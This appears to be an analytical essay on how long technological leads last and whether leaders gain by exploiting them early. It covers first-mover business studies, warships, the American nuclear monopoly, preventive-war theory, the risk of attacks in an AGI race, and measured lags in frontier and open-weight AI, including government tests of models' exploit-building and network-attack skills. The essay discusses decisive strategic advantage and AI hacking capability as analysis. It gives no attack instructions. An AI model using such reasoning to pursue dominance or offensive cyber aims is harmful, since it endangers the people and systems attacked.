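The model assumes that every system works safely and does what its operator intends, so more deployment can only help the leader. This is its most important limitation for a developer deciding whether to wait. The model can show how use might extend a lead, but not whether that gain outweighs the harm that testing might prevent.

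### Decisive strategic advantage

Sytsma's term adapts *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom uses in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an actor's lead that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If an actor could gain such an advantage, premise 4 would be true in the most extreme way, because the actor could stop anyone from ever catching up.

Bostrom's argument depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will probably finish it before anyone else starts. If it takes years, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time.

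Sytsma's version also works with a slower transition. A leader can pull away gradually through hardware and income even if its technology keeps leaking to the follower. Sytsma also claims less, leaving open whether economic dominance would turn into military or political power. A country can be much richer than a rival without being able to control it. The United States did not achieve world domination during the four years when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

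In Bostrom's fast transition, the leader could win by using its AI internally to improve that AI, without releasing it. Sytsma's hardware route, by contrast, takes years of earning and reinvesting income, which for a company would usually mean selling its product.

### What happened to firms that went first

Older evidence on firms favored pioneers. In one large business survey, pioneers in consumer goods reported an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. But *First to Market, First to Fail?* points out that such surveys missed pioneers that had failed and relied on a current employee to say whether the firm had been a pioneer. More than half of the businesses in the survey cited here called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

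*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) is the study of 50 markets that Hoppe cites. Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by using articles and books written while each market was young. They had enough information to measure the pioneer's performance in 36 of the markets.

| | Pioneers, in surveys | Pioneers, in historical records | Early leaders, in historical records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
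| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

An early leader is the firm with the largest share when the market begins to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the pioneer typically led for only about five years.

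The records also show that a company's success can lead people to misremember it as the first in its market. About 30 manufacturers were already selling copying machines when Xerox brought out its famous copier in 1959, yet many people think of Xerox as the pioneer. Apple was not the first to sell a personal computer either.

Golder and Tellis's comparison does not quite support their suggestion that firms might do better to let others explore a new market and then enter with large resources. They chose the early leaders because those firms had already won a growing market, so it is not surprising that many kept winning. A fair test would also count all the firms that waited and then failed.

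Failure may also be less bad than it sounds. The study counts a pioneer as failed when it stops selling under its original brand, but a critic told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, and they accept that a pioneer can benefit from a few years without competitors. Such a firm has gained from its lead even if the lead did not last.

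The failure rate was 67% for durable goods, such as video recorders, and 28% for goods that people buy repeatedly, such as detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 categories, finds that pioneers have smaller shares and fail more often where later entrants can use much newer technology. They also do worse where customers care most about quality, and better where customers want variety.

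Even a repeat purchase does not guarantee loyalty. In freeze-dried coffee, Maxim came first, but Taster's Choice overtook it by finding a better position in the market, an example given in *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998). Pioneers have done badly when products improve quickly and customers can compare each one with the next. Both conditions apply to AI, so this record is a warning to developers against relying on being first.

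### How fast industrial secrets leak

A firm can also lose its lead before it sells anything. In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals found out what they were doing. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Information spreads when engineers change jobs or talk to friends at other firms, when suppliers and customers pass on what they have seen, and when rivals read patents and take products apart.

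A rival can know how something works without being able to make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to spread between firms, and finds that the most common delay is 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. The two studies measure different stages. A rival may learn the details in the first year and need several more years to build on them.

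The value lost by waiting depends heavily on how long the lead is expected to last. If a lead lasted only as long as the secret, with an expected length of one year, a three-month delay would lose about 22% of its exclusive value. With an expected length of 4.8 years, the same delay would lose about 5%. The actual loss for a given capability depends on how much skill and equipment a rival needs in addition to the information.

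Mansfield's results support part of premise 2, because some of these leaks happen whether or not the firm uses its capability. The results also weaken the case for keeping a capability secret and unused, since a firm that expects its engineers to take the knowledge elsewhere within a year or so gains little by holding it back.

### Countries that adopted what others invented

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a major new technology through their whole economy than from inventing it or dominating the new industry. He focuses on *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and the computer, which improve work in many industries.

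In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, and British firms had pioneered many machine tools. The United States overtook both economically, which Ding attributes largely to its wide use of machinery for making interchangeable parts. It had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt that machinery. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American firms in many industries made better use of computers.

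Ding studies only a few cases, and the countries differed in other ways. The United States, for example, had more land and a faster-growing population than its European rivals. But his account explains why leading an important industry did not bring Germany or Japan the economic leadership that many people expected.

Kahl and Mitre make a similar argument about the United States and China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They describe separate contests to invent AI, to use it in the armed forces and the economy, and to supply it to the rest of the world. They think the United States narrowly leads the first but is much less secure in the others, partly because its government is slow to buy new technology and China installs more industrial robots.

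In Sytsma's terms, Ding argues that z matters more than x, and that the country with the larger z need not be the one that invented the technology. This supports using a capability widely at home but gives little reason for haste. The adoption Ding describes took decades and depended on training people, so a country that delayed a release by three months to test it would lose very little of the gain.

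### The navy that preferred to come second

For much of the nineteenth century, Britain had the largest navy in the world and avoided being first with new types of warship. Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the navy's ship designs, argued in 1858 that it was not in the interest of a country with so many ships to make a change that would render them obsolete, and that it should wait until a foreign power forced it to act.

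In 1859 France launched *Gloire*, a wooden battleship with iron armour. Britain launched *Warrior* 13 months later. It was larger and faster and had an iron hull, and British industry could build more such ships than French industry could. By the later 1860s Britain had the stronger armoured fleet. France's lead had lasted about a year, which was too short a time to build enough ships to exploit it.

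In 1905 Britain did the opposite. Under Admiral John Fisher, it began work on *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906. The ship had ten heavy guns, when most battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster than any of them. Critics complained that Fisher had made Britain's own battleships obsolete. Britain had more than twice as many as Germany, and now Germany could start building the new type from an almost equal position.

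Germany's first battleship of the new type entered service in October 1909. By then Britain had four, along with three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour. When war came in 1914, Britain's advantage in the new battleships was roughly three to two. Britain had turned a lead of almost three years into a lasting advantage, though a smaller one than it had held in the older ships.

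Whether Fisher was right to go first depends on what would have happened if he had waited. The United States was already planning battleships with only heavy guns, and Japan had started building one. If those ships were going to make Britain's existing fleet obsolete anyway, Britain could not have prevented this by waiting. Walker had no comparable reason to go first in 1858, because he could expect British shipyards to catch up before a French lead did much harm.

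Germany needed less than three years to match *Dreadnought*, but a modern weapon may take much longer to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) compare Germany's effort with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. They argue that weapons are now too complex to copy from designs and stolen files alone. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and the organisations they work for, and a rival can acquire it only through years of practice.

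The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, even though China had been able to study American work and had probably stolen some of it. When Gilli and Gilli wrote, the J-20 still lacked the engines it was designed for. China has since improved the engines and, by most public estimates, built more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, so complexity delayed imitation but did not prevent it. The delay did not depend on the United States using its fighters in war. The holder of a capability this hard to copy can wait longer before using it.

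## The American nuclear lead and the case for striking before it ended

From July 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would build them too, but not when. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, guessed three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take 20. A few weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. During these years, and for some time afterward, some officers, politicians and intellectuals argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the American lead ended.

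### Why a declining power might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree about who would probably win should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the *commitment problem* to explain why they may fail to do so when one of them is gaining strength. The rising state would promise to be moderate later in return for not being attacked now, but once it is strong it will have reason to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the promise.

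*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a version of the model that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose two states divide benefits worth $100 billion a year. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year its rival's new weapon will cut that to 40%. The winner of a war takes all the benefits, but the war permanently destroys 10% of them. Both states discount the future at about 5% a year.

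If the leader fights now, it can expect 80% of $90 billion, or $72 billion a year. If it waits, the rival could expect $54 billion a year from a war and will accept no less in peace, which leaves the leader at most $46 billion a year. Even if the leader keeps the whole $100 billion this year, peace is worth $974 billion to it in today's money, compared with $1,440 billion for war.

A permanent split that gave the leader $77 billion a year and the rival $23 billion would be better for both states than war now, which would leave the rival with an average of only $18 billion a year. But the leader has no reason to believe the rival would keep to the split, because next year the rival could get $54 billion by threatening war.

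Fearon stresses that a declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later. The leader in this example doesn't expect the rival to attack, and neither side has misjudged anything.

The size of the shift that makes war worthwhile depends on how destructive the war would be. Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d the share of the benefits that war destroys. In Powell's model, a very patient leader prefers to fight if

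Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys 10% of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 25%, the shift has to be above 33 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

The speed of the decline also matters. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 80% to 40% in even steps over 13 years or more, and it could keep the whole $100 billion a year in the meantime, it would do better to stay at peace. A rising state can also make itself safer by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon thinks European powers sometimes used territorial "compensation" this way.

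The historian A.J.P. Taylor believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon makes a weaker claim about his main example, Germany in 1914. Fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### The people who wanted to use the monopoly

Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were the most famous advocates of preventive war. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the logic was that Stalin's Soviet Union should face the preventive war that Hitler's Germany had escaped. Both mostly had an ultimatum in mind. Russell suggested that the West threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy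 Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

An ultimatum is attractive to a holder whose lead is running out because it could secure a lasting gain, such as a control treaty, without a war. But if the other side refuses, the holder has to start the war or admit that it was bluffing.

Some American officers wanted to attack without an ultimatum, though they usually said so in private. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes a classified memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs for President Truman and told him the decision was political and his to make.

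General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force is self-defence. The Soviet Union could have used the same argument to justify attacking American bomb production.

In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. Both men spoke about a year after the Soviet test. People still argued for preventive war after the United States lost its monopoly because it had far more bombs and expected that advantage to shrink too.

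### Why Washington declined

Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns against relying on this because Truman wrote it after deterrence had become the accepted doctrine, and because the war plans of the late 1940s aimed more at winning a war than at deterring one. A better guide is *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper that a State Department team led by Paul Nitze wrote in early 1950.

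Nitze's team compared four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. One argument for war, which they called "powerful", was that democracies may be unable to mobilise properly until they are fighting. But they expected that the Soviet government would not surrender after an atomic attack, and that its troops could still overrun most of Europe. The war would then be long and destroy much of what the United States was trying to protect.

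They also expected a surprise attack to disgust many Americans and even more Europeans, which would make it hard to build a stable order after a victory. This is an objection to premise 4, because it means that even a successful war might not have achieved its aim.

NSC 68 recommended using the American nuclear lead to rearm rather than to strike first. It warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to make a devastating surprise attack on the United States. Until then, it expected American atomic superiority to discourage Soviet aggression while the United States and its allies rearmed. American military spending rose from about 6% of national output in 1949 to about 14% in 1953, mostly after the Korean War began.

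This was expensive, and Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat. The Cold War went on for another four decades. But this argument favours war only if war would remove the threat, and Nitze's team doubted that it would.

### When the lead was strongest

Their doubts rested partly on a May 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs by a committee under General Hubert Harmon, which assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The *Harmon Report* (1949) estimated that the attack would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties among the cities' 28 million people, and would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%.

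The committee concluded that even if every bomb exploded on target, the attack would not by itself bring about surrender and might unite the population behind the government. This was a reasonable judgement, since the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War without surrendering. The committee still wanted to use the bombs if war came, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, was based on the assumption that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

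The United States could not have carried out even this attack when the planners drew it up in late 1948. The American figures below are official, and the Soviet ones are later estimates by outside researchers.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
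| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The United States was short of aircraft as well as bombs. In early 1948 the Air Force had about 30 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each bomb. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. By June 1950 the Air Force had more than 260 suitable aircraft, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

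The United States probably never had both a nuclear monopoly and enough bombs to win a war. In 1946 it owned all nine of the world's atomic bombs. People who argue for hurrying based only on how long a lead will last can miss this, because they treat the capability as fully developed from the day the lead begins.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the more serious opportunity to strike came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In 1950 and 1951, American officials thought the United States was too weak to risk a general war, which helps explain their caution in Korea. By 1953 rearmament had made American forces much stronger, while the Soviet Union still had few means of hitting the United States. Trachtenberg shows that preventive war was considered at higher levels of government than most historians had supposed. In a September 1953 memorandum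 to his Secretary of State, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear forces became a serious danger. Eisenhower rejected the idea. In a closed talk to senior officers that June, he asked what a victor would do with a ruined and starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out preventive war.

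*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The events of 1949 can't settle this, because the United States had too few bombs then, and military doubts alone would have been enough to produce the same decision. By 1954 those doubts were weaker, although a war would still have been terrible for Europe, and Eisenhower still refused to strike. His refusal makes it more believable that moral aversion, along with worry about what would follow a victory, held the United States back.

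### Whether the monopoly won anything in diplomacy

Even if the atomic bomb could not win a war, it might still have helped the United States negotiate a better peace. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would when he went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions and made a point of not looking frightened. On this account, the American monopoly made Stalin harder to bargain with but more careful about provoking a war.

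The Berlin blockade fits this account fairly well. In July 1948 the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. Newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none could carry the bomb. Stalin kept the blockade going until May 1949, but he did not shoot down the airlift's planes, though he could have. American officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. But the airlift's success in supplying the city explains the outcome about as well, and Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

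Korea provides better evidence that the monopoly had restrained Stalin. He refused Kim Il Sung's requests to invade the South in 1949 and approved the plan in 1950. A Soviet record of their talks that April includes the Soviet bomb among the reasons the Americans were less likely to intervene. The Communist victory in China's civil war and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea were other reasons. But if the bomb influenced him, the end of the monopoly mattered even though the United States still had about 300 bombs to his five or fewer.

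Political scientists who study larger numbers of cases also disagree. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than other states at using threats to change a rival's behaviour. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that the side with more nuclear weapons usually did better in a crisis. His crises all involved two nuclear powers, so they provide little evidence about a nuclear monopoly.

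The United States may have gained the most important benefit of its monopoly without having to demand it. While only America had the bomb, Western Europe began to recover and joined the United States in a military alliance, and both the recovery and the alliance lasted long after the monopoly ended. Nitze's team believed that American atomic strength had been holding the Soviet Union back, but it is impossible to know whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked.

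### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test forced the United States to decide whether to build a bomb hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against it. Most of its members hoped that American restraint would set an example. They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway.

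Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he ordered work on an American one to go ahead in January 1950. A few months later, Nitze's team wrote that a Soviet lead in thermonuclear weapons would greatly increase the risk of Soviet pressure or attack. The team also wrote that an American lead would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union, but only "for the time being".

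| Date | Test | Yield in megatons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1952 | First full American hydrogen device, Mike | 10.4 |
| November 1952 | American fission bomb, King | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet bomb with some thermonuclear fuel | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | American hydrogen bomb, Bravo | 15 |
| November 1955 | First Soviet hydrogen bomb of the modern type | 1.6 |

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Advisors* (1976) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He supposed that American scientists would have continued their research and that the Soviet test of 1953 would have prompted a full programme. In the worst case he thought plausible, the Soviet Union would have led only briefly. During that time the United States would have had King, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953, and many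 more bombs of other kinds.

The dates support him. Mike came 33 months after Truman's order and about 20 months after American physicists worked out the design that made it possible. Counting the same intervals from August 1953 would put the American test between April 1955 and May 1956, from seven months before the Soviet test of November 1955 to six months after it. Without Mike, Soviet scientists would also have had less proof that such a weapon could work, so their own test might have come later.

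York had the advantage of hindsight. Truman could not know that the Soviet Union would need until 1955, and a responsible president had to consider that it might be quicker. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main Soviet designers, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. This is a good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have held back in response. But it doesn't affect York's main point that delay would have done little harm even if the Soviet Union had kept going, because the older bombs were a close enough substitute to cover the gap. A lead is worth less, and losing it is less frightening, if the holder's existing capabilities can do most of the same job.

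### Missiles with several warheads

American scientists then found a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The United States first flew such a missile in 1968 and deployed it in June 1970, mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and was deploying it by 1975, so the American lead in deploying them lasted about five years.

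By then the original purpose had largely disappeared, because a 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defences. The Soviet Union also had larger missiles, the biggest of which could carry ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If each missile has a single warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 500 enemy missiles and has none left. If each missile has ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, and each knows the other does too.

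A capability can therefore leave both sides worse off when both have it. Once both countries had these missiles, each had reason to wish that neither did. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States deployed them, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences in 1969 and 1970.

He might have been able to negotiate a ban instead. At arms talks in 1970, the United States proposed a ban that covered tests and required on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so their version would have frozen their lead, while the Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers gain the knowledge they lacked. Neither side accepted the other's terms. A ban would have been easier to negotiate before the American tests, when both sides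 were starting from nothing.

The Soviet Union might have refused then too. But the United States already had missile submarines that could retaliate and that a Soviet first strike was unlikely to destroy, so waiting a year or two to see whether the Soviets would agree would have carried little risk. The United States and Russia eventually agreed in 1993 to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads, but the treaty never took effect.

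### Whether a race for AGI could lead to an attack

Some analysts think that a state might attack to stop a rival from building AGI. Burdette and Demelash examine what would make leaders more likely to do this in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, a finding the newsletter Import AI also highlights. This is especially true if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

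These are close to the conditions in Powell's model, in which a large, sudden shift in power leads to war. An attack also has to look likely to succeed with losses the attacker could bear. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is unlikely, and their estimate of its likelihood is among the lowest in this debate.

The four necessary beliefs are related, since someone who expects AI to improve itself explosively will probably also expect a decisive and lasting advantage. If leaders had an even chance of holding each belief, multiplying the four chances would give about 6%, but the true chance that they held all four could be several times higher. Even leaders who hold all four can still be afraid to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

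*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's theory but is more pessimistic, finding a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is over what leaders will believe about a technology that does not yet exist. Import AI concludes from this that people who persuade governments that AI will transform the balance of power may be making an attack more likely, even if they are right.

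Leaders would also have to know when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to act. In September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust within days of the Soviet test, and everyone could agree on what it meant, but a training run in a data centre leaves no comparable evidence.

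A state might prefer sabotage to open war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give its owner dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that such threats would leave each side watching the other in near paranoia, ready to act on ambiguous evidence. Sabotage is more tempting than war because it demands less, but it may only delay a project, as Stuxnet did. If each attack gained only a few months, a state would have to keep attacking while its rival learned to hide and protect its work.

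A leading country can partly control how rivals see its lead. If it conceals a large advance, a rival that suspects the truth may imagine something worse. In Fearon's model, a rising state is safer if it can limit what it will be able to do with its strength. However, nobody can enforce a promise to share the benefits of AI.

The country that fears falling behind can also make itself less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it. This resembles the build-up that Nitze's team chose over war in 1950. A country that can cope with a rival's AGI has less to lose when the rival builds it, and so has less reason to attack beforehand.

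## How long leads in AI last

A country that fears falling behind in AI and a developer deciding whether to wait both need to know roughly how fast rivals catch up. Several organisations publish measurements of this lag for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general models. Their figures range from seven weeks to 14 months, largely because they measure different things.

### How long a model stays on top

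Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed on top for 100 days.

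Companies keep their leads for longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another for a total of 161 days before Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher.

Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In its mid-2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 was second with 161.00, but each score had a margin of error of several points. If Fable 5 had scored slightly higher, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have ended without anyone gaining a noticeably better model.

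### How far behind the followers are

A better guide to a lead is how long followers take to reach the leader's level. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the leading model had been no better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

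Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but in earlier years some came from the American company Meta, so the open-weight and Chinese averages cover different developers.

Hacking skills matter more than a general score to someone deciding whether to withhold a model that can break into computers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on these skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, and had the models attack a simulated company network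 called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also measured it, comparing it with American models overall and on cyber tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured it using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

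| Measure | Closed model closest to GLM-5.2 | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, slightly ahead | About 7 months |

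Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that GLM-5.2 rivals GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic ability, meaning the ability to work through long tasks by itself. Those two models were less than two months old at the time.

The lag also depends on the follower and the skill measured. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* cites CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, was about eight months behind overall. AISI estimated it was five months behind on short cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

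All these figures give the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched. That age is a good forecast of how long the follower will take to match today's best closed model only if progress is steady. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

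Measured lags run from one release date to another, but a lead begins when a developer gains the capability, which can be months before release. OpenAI, for example, spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If a leader holds a model for three months before release and its follower releases immediately, a measured lag of six months corresponds to an actual lead of nine months.

The estimated loss from waiting depends heavily on the figure used for the expected lead. If the chance of a rival catching up stays constant over time, a three-month delay loses 53% of a capability's exclusive value when the expected lead is four months, 35% when it is seven months, and 28% when it is nine. A developer that mistook the seven weeks at the top of the index for its expected lead would estimate the loss at 84%.

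### Losing first place without losing the capability

A model's owner loses the model's exclusive value only when a rival can do the particular thing that made it valuable. A model can therefore fall to second place on a general index without its owner losing any of that value, and the index may not show when the loss does happen.

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American developers still had a large lead in the most dangerous cyber skill, building exploits that let an attacker run code of their choosing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models, tested without their usual safeguards, built such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

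The American lead looked less secure on the network test. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that solving the test was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a run on this network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus. The simulation leaves out defenders, who may notice failed attempts on a real network. Even so, an attacker can make do with a much less reliable model, and so can have an adequate equivalent to the leading model well before a company that needs consistent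 results does.

### Whether the gap closed or widened in late 2026

By autumn 2026, some reports suggested that open models had nearly caught up with the best closed ones at hacking, while others warned that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind. The test results behind these reports conflict less than the headlines do.

The most favourable result for open models came from A Security, an Israeli firm. It planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models follow the same 100 leads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with the best of the five closed models. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw in 14. None of the closed models came from Anthropic, and the two the magazine names, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6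 Sol, were not their makers' strongest.

Scores are also close on Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard*, where fewer than eight percentage points separate first place from thirteenth. Kimi K3 never managed to take control of Chrome's software in the government test, yet it scores 75.2% on CyberBench, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. A benchmark on which most good models score about the same is little help in telling which of them can do the hardest tasks.

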